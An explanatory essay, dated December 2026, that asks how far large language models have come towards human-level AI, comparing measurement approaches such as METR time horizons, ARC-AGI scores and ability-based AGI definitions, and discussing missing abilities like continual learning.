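# How far large language models have come towards human-level AI, and what ten more years could bring

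## The question, the training approach and the terms

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Human-level AI, which much of the literature calls artificial general intelligence or AGI, means AI that matches capable people across nearly all cognitive work. Many of the largest AI organisations aim to build it in the coming decade. Specialists disagree widely about how close current methods of building LLMs have come to human-level AI, and about whether those methods can achieve it.

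One hopeful answer is that the field has covered only a small part of the distance, that much room therefore remains, and that ten more years of gains would produce systems that rarely fail and that outdo any professor in the professor's own subject. That answer rests on four premises:

1. There is a distance to human-level AI that people can measure, at least roughly.
2. The LLM paradigm, meaning the present approach to building these models, has covered a small part of it.
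3. Progress will continue for about ten years.
4. Ten years of such progress would be enough for reliability (success nearly every time on tasks within the system's ability, and a warning when it has failed) and for superhuman academic expertise.

The second premise depends on the first, because "a small part" only has meaning on a scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no such scale exists, because no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount, as a degree Celsius does. If this is right, "a tenth of the way" is meaningless, though "cannot yet do this job" still makes sense. The third premise doesn't follow from the second, because the distance left to human-level AI doesn't determine how fast progress will be or whether it will get there. The fourth is somewhat separate from the rest, since a system could surpass every living mathematician and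 still be unable to run a small office.

### Three positions

Andrew Ng, the machine-learning researcher behind the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, thinks AI is at an early stage with much room to improve. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he expects piecemeal improvements to keep driving rapid progress through many more years of hard work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also thinks AI is at an early stage, but he expects the current approach to fall short of AGI. In *The last few months have been devastating*, he calls anyone who expects the current paradigm to be close to AGI "delusional" and recommends a different research strategy, which he set out in 2020. In support, he cites the remark by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, that AGI is a decade away, although that estimate is equally consistent with Ng's view.

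When OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September 2026, it said that AGI may have arrived or be imminent, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had gone further in July, saying that we are now "in the singularity", a phase of runaway self-improvement. Mapping Ignorance's *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026) disputes his claim. OpenAI sells Astra, which is a reason to discount its statements somewhat. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who pursued AGI when it was unfashionable, told Musser that Astra does only things he could do himself, though it does them faster.

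Ng and Marcus could agree on every detail of how a model fails at a task and still disagree about what more of the same work would achieve. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) discusses an analogy that illustrates this disagreement. A taller tower or a hot-air balloon brings people closer to the moon, but only a rocket gets there. Carlini, a machine-learning researcher, once believed that LLMs were like the towers. He now objects that physics explains why towers and balloons fail, whereas nobody has found a comparable law for LLMs, and LLMs have kept passing the limits that people proposed instead. He still expects some fundamental obstacle but says he has no idea what it will be.

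The date of a statement matters in this debate. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how predicted timelines shortened after the first reasoning models of late 2024, scepticism returned during 2025, and many experts in early 2026 suddenly expected an imminent explosion of machine intelligence. Carlini wrote in March 2025 and Marcus late that year, both before the results of 2026.

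### How developers build the models

The process starts with pretraining. Developers train a transformer, a type of neural network that relates each piece of a text to the pieces before it, on much of the public web. At every point in the text, the network assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the one that actually came next gets a higher probability in future. The average penalty for poor predictions is called the pretraining loss. The penalty is 1 bit if the network gave the correct word or fragment a probability of one half, and 3 bits if it gave one eighth.

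Developers chose word prediction because it has plenty of training data, not because the task is especially useful. Training needs trillions of examples with known answers, and *Process vs. Product*, from Am I Stronger Yet?, points out that any text people have written supplies them. But labs have already used nearly all the open web, according to Ng, and to improve a model in a niche of medicine or finance they now have to find or generate data, clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase what remains.

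After pretraining, a network continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers fine-tune it to make it more helpful. They train it on sample conversations that people have written, then ask people to compare pairs of answers and train the model to give the kind they prefer.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, on tasks that a computer can check. Carlini describes how engineers at the Chinese company DeepSeek made the R1 model by giving an earlier model hard problems and training it to do more of whatever had led to right answers and less of whatever had led to wrong ones. Because the checking is automatic, the model can learn from vast numbers of attempts without human involvement. For skills such as using a web browser, developers build simulated environments in which the model practises. Ng stresses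 that building these environments is laborious and that each covers only a narrow set of tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that these later stages have begun to match and overtake pretraining in the computing power they use, so much of developers' spending now goes on something other than training models to predict the next word.

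Two further gains come after training, when the model is used. A reasoning model writes out intermediate working, sometimes at great length, before it answers. Each extra word means another pass through the network, so a hard problem can receive more computation than an easy one. According to Carlini, this technique has already partly overcome a limit that people once claimed for LLMs, that they could never reason beyond a fixed number of steps. An agent is a model inside a program that passes the model's output to tools, such as a browser or a code interpreter, and feeds the results back, repeating this until the job is finished.

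The parameters stay frozen throughout. An agent that works out on Monday how a company's accounts fit together has to work it out again on Tuesday, unless it has kept notes.

### Growth or replacement

People disagree about whether a model that kept updating its parameters after training would still count as the same approach. Genewein and colleagues report a relatively broad consensus that the current approach will not reach human-level AI. The missing abilities they name include much longer memory, continual learning (gaining lasting knowledge and skill from experience after training has ended) and sound decision-making in interactive environments. They class adding any of these as an evolution of the current paradigm, and reserve "paradigm shift" for more drastic changes, such as a completely new architecture, hardware that imitates neurons, or reinforcement learning from the start in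 place of text prediction.

Their distinction between evolution and replacement is inconsistent in places. They discuss designs such as Mamba under evolution, although Mamba dispenses with attention, the mechanism that defines a transformer. World models, meaning internal representations of how an environment behaves, appear under both headings. They also count a topic as evolution partly because a large research community already works on it with leading models, and by that standard any replacement would become an evolution once it was popular. A clearer test is whether a large transformer pretrained on text remains at the core. If it does, the change is an evolution, which covers tools, longer memory, new kinds of reinforcement learning, and continual learning that updates an existing LLM. A system without the transformer or the pretraining is a replacement.

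The test doesn't settle which kind of continual learning will work. One commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten insists that it takes an architecture which modern LLMs lack, and quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who believes that nobody can turn the later stages of LLM training into a real continual-learning algorithm. If a lab announces a system that learns on the job and has an LLM at its core, the field will still be on Ng's long road. If Byrnes is right, such a system won't be built around an LLM, and Marcus could say that LLMs stopped where he expected.

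Something like this has happened once. Carlini recalls that in the months before the first reasoning models, people were saying that LLMs had levelled off and that nothing better than GPT-4 would come. Then reinforcement learning produced large gains. Anyone who used "LLM" to mean pretraining alone could still claim that LLMs had levelled off, but by the test above, the paradigm had grown to include reinforcement learning.

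### Four terms of measurement

A verifiable task has a result that a computer can check quickly, such as a proof in a formal language or a program that comes with tests. A judgment task has no quick, clear check. The standard example is choosing a research question, since years may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good. Most real projects mix the two. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, for example, but someone still has to judge whether it is the program the customer needed. The distinction matters because reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a judgment task has none that is both quick to obtain and trustworthy.

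The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sets out the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most of its tasks, which come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, it pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. With t for the human time, the probability of success is

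p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% horizon (at t = h the formula gives one half) and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Mythos, a model from the company Anthropic, *Current Limitations of LLMs* gives about 17 hours at 50% success, 3 hours at 80% and 4 minutes at 99%. The first two figures put b near 0.8, and the formula then yields a little over 3 minutes at 99%. The 4-minute figure therefore looks more like a reading from the curve than a count of successes, and METR itself warns that an accurate 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

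People often misread the measure. It describes how difficult tasks are, not how long a model can run. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. The human in the comparison is new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and needs longer than someone who knows it well.

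The horizons of the newest models are also imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because METR's suite held so few very long tasks. The doubling time, the period in which the best models' horizon doubles, is more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks the analysis to include the uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But even a steady doubling time need not mean that difficulty rises in steady steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which uses data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, finds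 that the step from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range of tasks. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes a single score that combines nearly 40 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Few models have taken all of them, so Epoch AI uses the overlaps to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, much as a chess rating compares players who have never met. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum, so no score marks human level. When the index came out, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between those two models equal four doublings, or tasks 16 times as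 long. The index has the same weaknesses as its benchmarks, including that developers can tune their models to do well on them.

### The best models in December 2026

By December 2026 the best models could complete long pieces of verifiable work but remained much weaker at judgment. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the finding that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold each year. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, as well as proofs of major results in mathematics.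 METR also asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and the staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026); models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did reach "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, where models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Models performed far worse in everyday work than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at 80% success, the task lengths inferred from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its staff's use of the models.

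## How distance to human-level AI can be measured

To say that AI is some fraction of the way to human level, one needs a starting point, a target and a unit that stays the same size between them. Lewis's objection was about the unit. The target is as much of a problem, because some researchers compare AI with a typical adult and others with a skilled professional or a whole panel of people. Depending on these choices, estimates of how far models from 2025 and 2026 have come towards human level range from 0.05% to 100%.

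### A percentage from tests of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes the most explicit attempt to express progress towards human-level AI as a percentage. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The 33 people who signed the definition include Gary Marcus. To make it measurable, the paper uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores rise and fall together. The theory, which most major IQ tests follow, puts general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

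Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each 10 points out of 100, and divided those points among narrower skills. Of the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction gets 4, deduction 2, theory of mind (working out what other people believe) 2, and planning and adaptation 1 each. Evaluators award the points by hand, using task descriptions and the best test data available at the time, so developers can't raise the score just by training on one fixed set of questions.

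| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

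Both models scored zero on storage, which covers tasks such as recalling the name of someone the user introduced yesterday or applying a formatting rule from earlier in the week. On retrieval, both came up with ideas and words quickly but scored 0 out of 4 points for avoiding hallucination, the invention of false facts. Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still lists only these two models, so the latest official score, 57%, describes the state of the art in August 2025.

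The total rose by 30 points in about two and a half years. A straight line through the two totals would reach 100 about three or four years after GPT-5. But storage contributed nothing to the rise, and if it stayed at zero while the other nine abilities reached full marks, the total would stop at 90. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that such a system would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it, and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

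"A Definition of AGI" concedes that weighting its ten abilities equally is only one reasonable choice. GPT-5 scores 57% with equal weights, but it would score 44% if long-term memory storage, on which it scores zero, counted for 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally.

Other weights wouldn't satisfy Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, who objects to averaging as such. An average lets brilliance at mathematics make up for having no memory, whereas in people the abilities depend on one another, and in engineered systems the weakest part often limits the whole. Fourati therefore uses a family of averages with an adjustable penalty for unevenness. With s₁ to s₁₀ for the ten scores,

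M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more, and at p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58%, the ordinary average Fourati gives, to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

The 24% is less reliable than it looks. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with an arbitrary tiny positive number. GPT-5 has one zero among its ten scores, so making that number a thousand times larger would raise its geometric mean from 16% to about 32%. Fourati also argues that 24% fits GPT-5's results on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, where versions of the model scored 10% and 18%, better than 58% does. Newer systems have since passed 90% on that test, so agreement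 with it in 2025 is weak evidence that a score measures the whole distance to human-level AI.

Still, Fourati is right that an average hides bottlenecks. How heavily to penalise them depends on the work. A model can prove a theorem in one long session without remembering last week, but it needs that memory to run an office, so a high average would be misleading for that job.

### A profile of abilities

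*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework Google DeepMind published in March, lists ten faculties and gives no total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic ones.

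To compare a system with people, evaluators first test it on a broad set of tasks for each faculty, preferably tasks that have never been public. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate what share of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some ordinary work. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

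So far this is only a plan. The published profiles describe three imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues consider existing tests too weak to profile real ones, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

The two frameworks would probably rate the same model differently. Hendrycks and colleagues try to measure the underlying ability, and they think workarounds can make a model look more capable than it is. Their main example is a developer who puts an entire project into the model's working memory because the model can't store anything for longer. Burnell and colleagues measure only what a system achieves, and they test it together with its built-in tools. An agent that writes good notes to a file might therefore score zero for memory storage under the first framework and reach a respectable percentile for memory under the second.

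Equal gains in percentile also don't represent equal gains in ability. If scores follow a bell curve, a system that improves by one standard deviation from the median overtakes 34% of the population. A second improvement of the same size overtakes only 14%, and a third about 2%. On a chart of percentiles, progress would appear to stall near the top even if ability were rising steadily.

The result also depends on which people AI is compared with. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers fill most jobs with specialists, not randomly chosen adults. An earlier DeepMind framework did compare AI with skilled people, calling a system "competent AGI" if it beat half of them across a wide range of non-physical tasks and "expert AGI" if it beat 90%. Its 2025 update rated the models of the time "emerging", one level below competent. A model could beat the median adult on all ten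 faculties and still be rated "emerging".

### Puzzle benchmarks

The ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, measure how efficiently a system learns something new. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies the rule to a new grid. Only an exact answer counts. The puzzles need no language or specialist knowledge.

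*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems scored below 20% on the first version of the ARC puzzles until 2024 and had passed 96% by February 2026. The second version combines more rules in each puzzle. The winner of its 2025 contest, which limits computing power, scored 24%. Vahdati and colleagues found a similar drop between versions in every type of system and took it as a sign that these systems are fundamentally limited in how well they can combine steps they already know.

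The 2026 contest makes that conclusion hard to defend. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's entry scored 91.25% and that four teams in all passed 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard using a freely available Chinese model and four graphics processors, without an internet connection. Frieder attributes the result to many small improvements in design and training rather than a single breakthrough.

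Whether 91% is above human level depends on whether the comparison is with an average person or a group. The average person who took the second version scored about 60%, well below the best entries. Panels of people, taken together, solved everything, which leaves the best entries 9 points behind.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games that have no instructions. A player has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it, and is scored on how few actions this takes compared with people. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that in spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has reached 100%.

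Those last two results come from a favourable set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for the same model in the standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the favourable set-up, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect of these features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. So a score can differ by 37 points depending on whether evaluators count the memory system as part of the model, and the two frameworks above differ on the same question.

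Astra played efficiently by the test's standard. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the series, had tested about 500 members of the public. In the favourable set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. It was much less cost-efficient, at $17,000 to $50,000 per run, while the human testers earned about $13 per game plus small bonuses.

ARC Prize intended the series to measure the "residual gap" between AI and AGI. By that measure, the gap closed in about five months. But ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals that much of the real world lacks, and it is planning harder tests. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that this pattern is general because, as AI masters one challenge after another, people learn how much else human-level ability involves and raise their estimate of the total distance. Suppose a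 field has covered 10 units of an estimated 100, and after a good year has covered 30 of an estimated 300. It has tripled its achievements but is still a tenth of the way. ARC Prize had announced when it launched the test that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it would be unfair to suspect it of changing the goal to avoid admitting success.

There is also doubt about how much puzzle scores reveal about useful work. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, compared models' ARC-AGI results with their standing on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and with their results on practical tasks such as extracting names from text. The rankings differed considerably. Dhar and colleagues would rather measure a model by its expected performance over a broad range of tasks:

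E(M) = the average of f(t), with tasks t drawn from a distribution Q

Here f(t) is how well model M does on task t, and Q determines how often each kind of task comes up. This measure is closer to what users care about, but it brings back the problem of weights, because someone has to choose Q. Present models would be near the target if Q were full of programming tasks, but much further away if it resembled a manager's week. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index both fell short of the standard that Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

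### Experts' estimates for their own fields

Another approach is to ask experienced researchers how far their field has come. *AI Progress Estimate* describes an informal survey conducted between 2012 and 2017 by the economist Robin Hanson, who worked in AI from 1985 to 1993. He asked about fifteen experts, mostly people he met at conferences and talks, how much of the distance to human-level ability their subfield had covered in the previous twenty years. His own answer, for work on probability, was 5–10%.

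Most other estimates were in the same range or lower. Melanie Mitchell gave 5% for reasoning by analogy, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation, Claire Cardie 20% for language processing and Aaron Dollar less than 1% for robotic grasping. In constraint satisfaction, which includes problems such as timetabling, two experts said that computers had already reached human level twenty years earlier. In the table in *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (AI Impacts, 2014, later extended), four answers mention acceleration, three a steady pace and two a slowdown.

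Hanson turned the fractions into forecasts by assuming a constant pace. A field that covers 5% of the distance in 20 years would then need 400 years to cover all of it, and one that covers 10% would need 200. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies this method to all the answers he collected and gets a median of 372 years, counted from 2020. The same method gives 36 years for a larger 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers.

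Part of the difference comes from who answered. Hanson chose people with at least twenty years in their field. In the 2016 survey, the median was 142 years among the eight people with that much experience and 24 years among the 69 with less than ten years. Newcomers may have overrated the progress they saw. They may also have arrived just as the field sped up, and 67% of all respondents reported acceleration.

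Hindsight favours the second explanation, at least for language. Cardie's 20% in 2013 implied another 80 years at a constant pace. Twelve years later, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing. Their test is narrower than the whole field of language processing, but even with a generous allowance for that, the forecast was decades too long. The 20% may have been accurate, but it was a mistake to assume that the remaining 80% would proceed at the same pace.

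The survey can't be used to measure how far AI has to go now, because its last answer dates from September 2017, before any LLM existed, and each expert had a private idea of what 10% of the distance meant. It remains useful as a warning against assuming that the wait will be long because only a small part of the distance has been covered. Designers of newer surveys could also copy one of its precautions. Hanson asked about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, so that nobody could redefine the field around whatever had worked.

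### Human working time

The time horizon is measured in hours, a unit everyone agrees on. It still doesn't give a single figure for the fraction of the distance covered, even with the target set at a working year of 2,000 hours. In rounded figures, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a horizon of about 2 seconds, and the best models of late 2026 have one of about 40 hours, or a working week.

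The models have come 2% of the way if progress is measured in hours (40 of 2,000), but 74% if it is measured in doublings of the horizon. Going from 2 seconds to 40 hours multiplies the horizon by 72,000, which takes about 16.1 doublings. Going from 2 seconds to 2,000 hours takes about 21.8.

Both calculations are correct, but both answers change with the target, as the table shows. The table's last column assumes that the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the recent rate Faisal reported from METR's tests.

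| Target | Progress in hours | Progress in doublings | Doublings left | Time left at 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 24% | 89% | 2.1 | 7 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 2% | 74% | 5.6 | 20 months |
| Forty-year career (80,000 hours) | 0.05% | 60% | 11.0 | 3.3 years |

The fraction completed also depends on the starting point. Counting from a later model with a one-hour horizon instead of from GPT-2 reduces it from 74% to 49%. Since 5.6 doublings remain in either case, the number of doublings left is more useful than the fraction completed for estimating how long the rest will take.

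A scale is good for forecasting time if equal steps along it have taken roughly equal periods. Hours are a very poor scale by this standard. The models took between seven and eight years to gain their first 40 hours, and at that average pace the other 1,960 would take about 370 years. This nearly matches the figure from Hanson's survey, which also assumes constant additions. Even a forecast for later in 2026, made early that year, would have been too low. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours that February, according to Akimov (2026) in *AGI Progress Journal*, slightly above Cotra's figure. A straight line in hours from GPT-2 through that point would have predicted about 16 hours by September. The best models reached about 40, although METR's change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

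Doublings have come at a much steadier pace, so they are better for predicting time, but they may be a poor measure of the effort required. If, for illustration, each doubling of the horizon required twice as much computing power, the remaining 5.6 doublings would require about 50 times as much as developers use today. The models would then be 74% of the way in doublings but only 2% of the way in computing power, and the 20-month forecast would hold only if developers could pay for the rest in time. Better algorithms could reduce the computing power needed, while a shortage of money or electricity could cause delays.

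All these figures refer to 50% success, but the required success rate matters as much as the length of the tasks. Claude Mythos's time horizon, given in the previous section, falls from 17 hours at 50% success to about 4 minutes at 99%. That is a difference of 8 doublings, more than the 5.6 doublings between a working week and a working year.

A count of doublings covers only the kinds of work included in the tasks, which are mostly software work with checkable results. It can't forecast progress in an ability that hasn't begun to improve, such as long-term memory storage, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero.

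## Abilities that present models are said to lack

People who think LLMs have covered only a small part of the distance to human-level AI often start from a list of missing abilities instead of a measurement. Their argument has three premises:

1. Human-level work requires certain abilities, such as learning on the job.
2. LLMs lack those abilities.
3. More of the same training will not supply them.

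If all three hold, the LLM paradigm will stop short of human-level AI however much developers spend on it. It could still cover much of intelligence, unless the missing abilities make up most of it. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks they do. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he praises LLMs as a breakthrough in the skilful use of language, but estimates that language makes up "20 percent or a quarter" of intelligence. He doesn't explain how he arrived at the figure.

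Whether the first premise holds depends on the kind of work. Four scholars at the University of California San Diego have argued in *Nature* that AGI is already here. Johnson, describing their case, mentions a Turing test from March 2025 in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. But a short chat doesn't require the lasting memory that an employee needs by the second week of a job.

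### Karpathy's interview and what he has said since

Andrej Karpathy estimated in October 2025 that AGI was a decade away. In Patel's podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy*, he explained that an agent should be like an employee or intern one could hire, but nobody hires agents that way because "they just don't work". He said that agents aren't intelligent enough, handle images and other media poorly, use computers badly, and can't learn continually, so they forget what people tell them.

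His figure of ten years was an intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions succeed and fail. He thought the problems were solvable but hard, which for him averaged out to a decade. Two of his own projects informed his view of how progress happens. At OpenAI he had worked on an early agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, and it failed because random clicking almost never earned a reward. Agents became feasible only once LLMs enabled them to understand what was on the screen. He also rebuilt a neural network from 1989 with the algorithms of 33 years later. This halved its errors, but further gains required ten times as much data and much longer training. He therefore expected data, hardware, software and algorithms all to keep contributing, and the systems of 2035 still to be giant neural networks that learn by gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of parameters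 to reduce error. His decade was thus mostly an estimate for extending the present approach, and it gives little support to people who think the approach will fail.

He expected slow progress partly because of his own experience as a programmer. He had just written nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for building a small chatbot from start to finish, and had found coding agents of little use. He had written his own routine to keep eight processors in step, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard component. He concluded that the models were bad at writing code that nobody had written before. Since AI research consists largely of writing such code, he doubted that AI would soon speed up its own development.

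That reason became much weaker within months. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 and left about 80% to agents in December, when they crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* gives his account of an agent that built a video-analysis dashboard in 30 minutes, a job that he says would have taken a weekend three months before. By March 2026 he had hardly typed a line of code since December, according to Fortune (2026). A later Fortune profile (2026) reports that he also gave an agent the training code of a small language model that month and let it work alone for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which cut the training time of a larger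 model by 11%. In May he joined Anthropic to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

He still saw serious weaknesses. In the post that announced his change of habits, he complained that agents build on wrong assumptions without checking them, don't ask when they are confused, and write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. His changed opinion of coding agents also doesn't mean he changed his forecast for AGI. The October list included continual learning, which none of his later successes depended on.

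### Continual learning and lasting memory

An LLM holds information from its training in its parameters, and the text of the current session in its context window, the stretch of text it can read at once. Patel compared the two for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which learned from about 15 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). The parameters have room for about 0.07 bits per training token, while the model stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in the context, or 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the parameters to a hazy recollection of something one read a year ago, and the context to working memory.

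Keeping everything in the context would take a lot of computer memory. At 320 kilobytes per token, a million tokens take up 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model itself. Newer designs store less, but the amount still grows with every token. People seem to solve the problem during sleep, when the brain turns some of the day's experience into long-term memory. Karpathy sees no equivalent in LLMs, and suggests that each user might eventually have a small set of personal parameters that the system updates from experience.

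Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, explained to Sequoia Capital why the obvious method of continual learning, training the model on each new experience, fails. An update from a single example damages what the network already knows, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Developers can avoid this by pooling examples. As Javed understands it, the programming tool Cursor collects data from a great many users and updates its autocomplete model in one large batch. He accepts this as continual learning, but it doesn't let a single company teach its own copy of the model that company's habits.

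Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He would give every parameter its own step size, which determines how far one example can move it, and have the network learn these sizes during training. Most parameters would then barely move, so old knowledge would survive. He would also keep adding new units with random settings, as in continual backpropagation, an algorithm he and his colleagues described in *Nature*. In ordinary training, the network gets random settings only at the start and gradually loses the variety they provide. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new foundation model from scratch to benefit, because an existing model never learned its step sizes. If they applied the method to a transformer and pretrained it on text, the result would still extend the LLM paradigm.

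Developers have so far dealt with this by putting the memory outside the parameters, in notes and condensed histories. This has worked better than critics expected, since models with frozen parameters can now finish week-long tasks. But notes store facts better than they store skills. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can learn to walk again by watching their feet, but this takes two or three years of practice that no written instructions could replace. Notes may be enough for much office work, which needs facts and procedures. Jobs that people master only through practice are a harder case, and a model can finish a week-long task without becoming lastingly better at its work.

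### Learning from little data

The BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, uses 100 million words as a rough estimate of what a child has heard by age 13. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is about 11 trillion words, or 110,000 times as many.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks counting words leaves out most of the data children learn from. He calculated in 2024 that a four-year-old, after some 16,000 waking hours, has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest LLMs had been trained on. On this view, children have better data rather than a more efficient way of learning, because they can see how the physical world behaves and text doesn't show this. But much of what reaches the eyes is repetitive, and children born blind also learn to speak and reason, so vision can't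 be the main reason a child needs so few words.

Another reply is that evolution did part of the child's learning in advance. Karpathy's example is the zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth, too soon to have learned how. He calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a network the starting point that animals inherit. If he is right, it is unfair to compare pretraining with a childhood.

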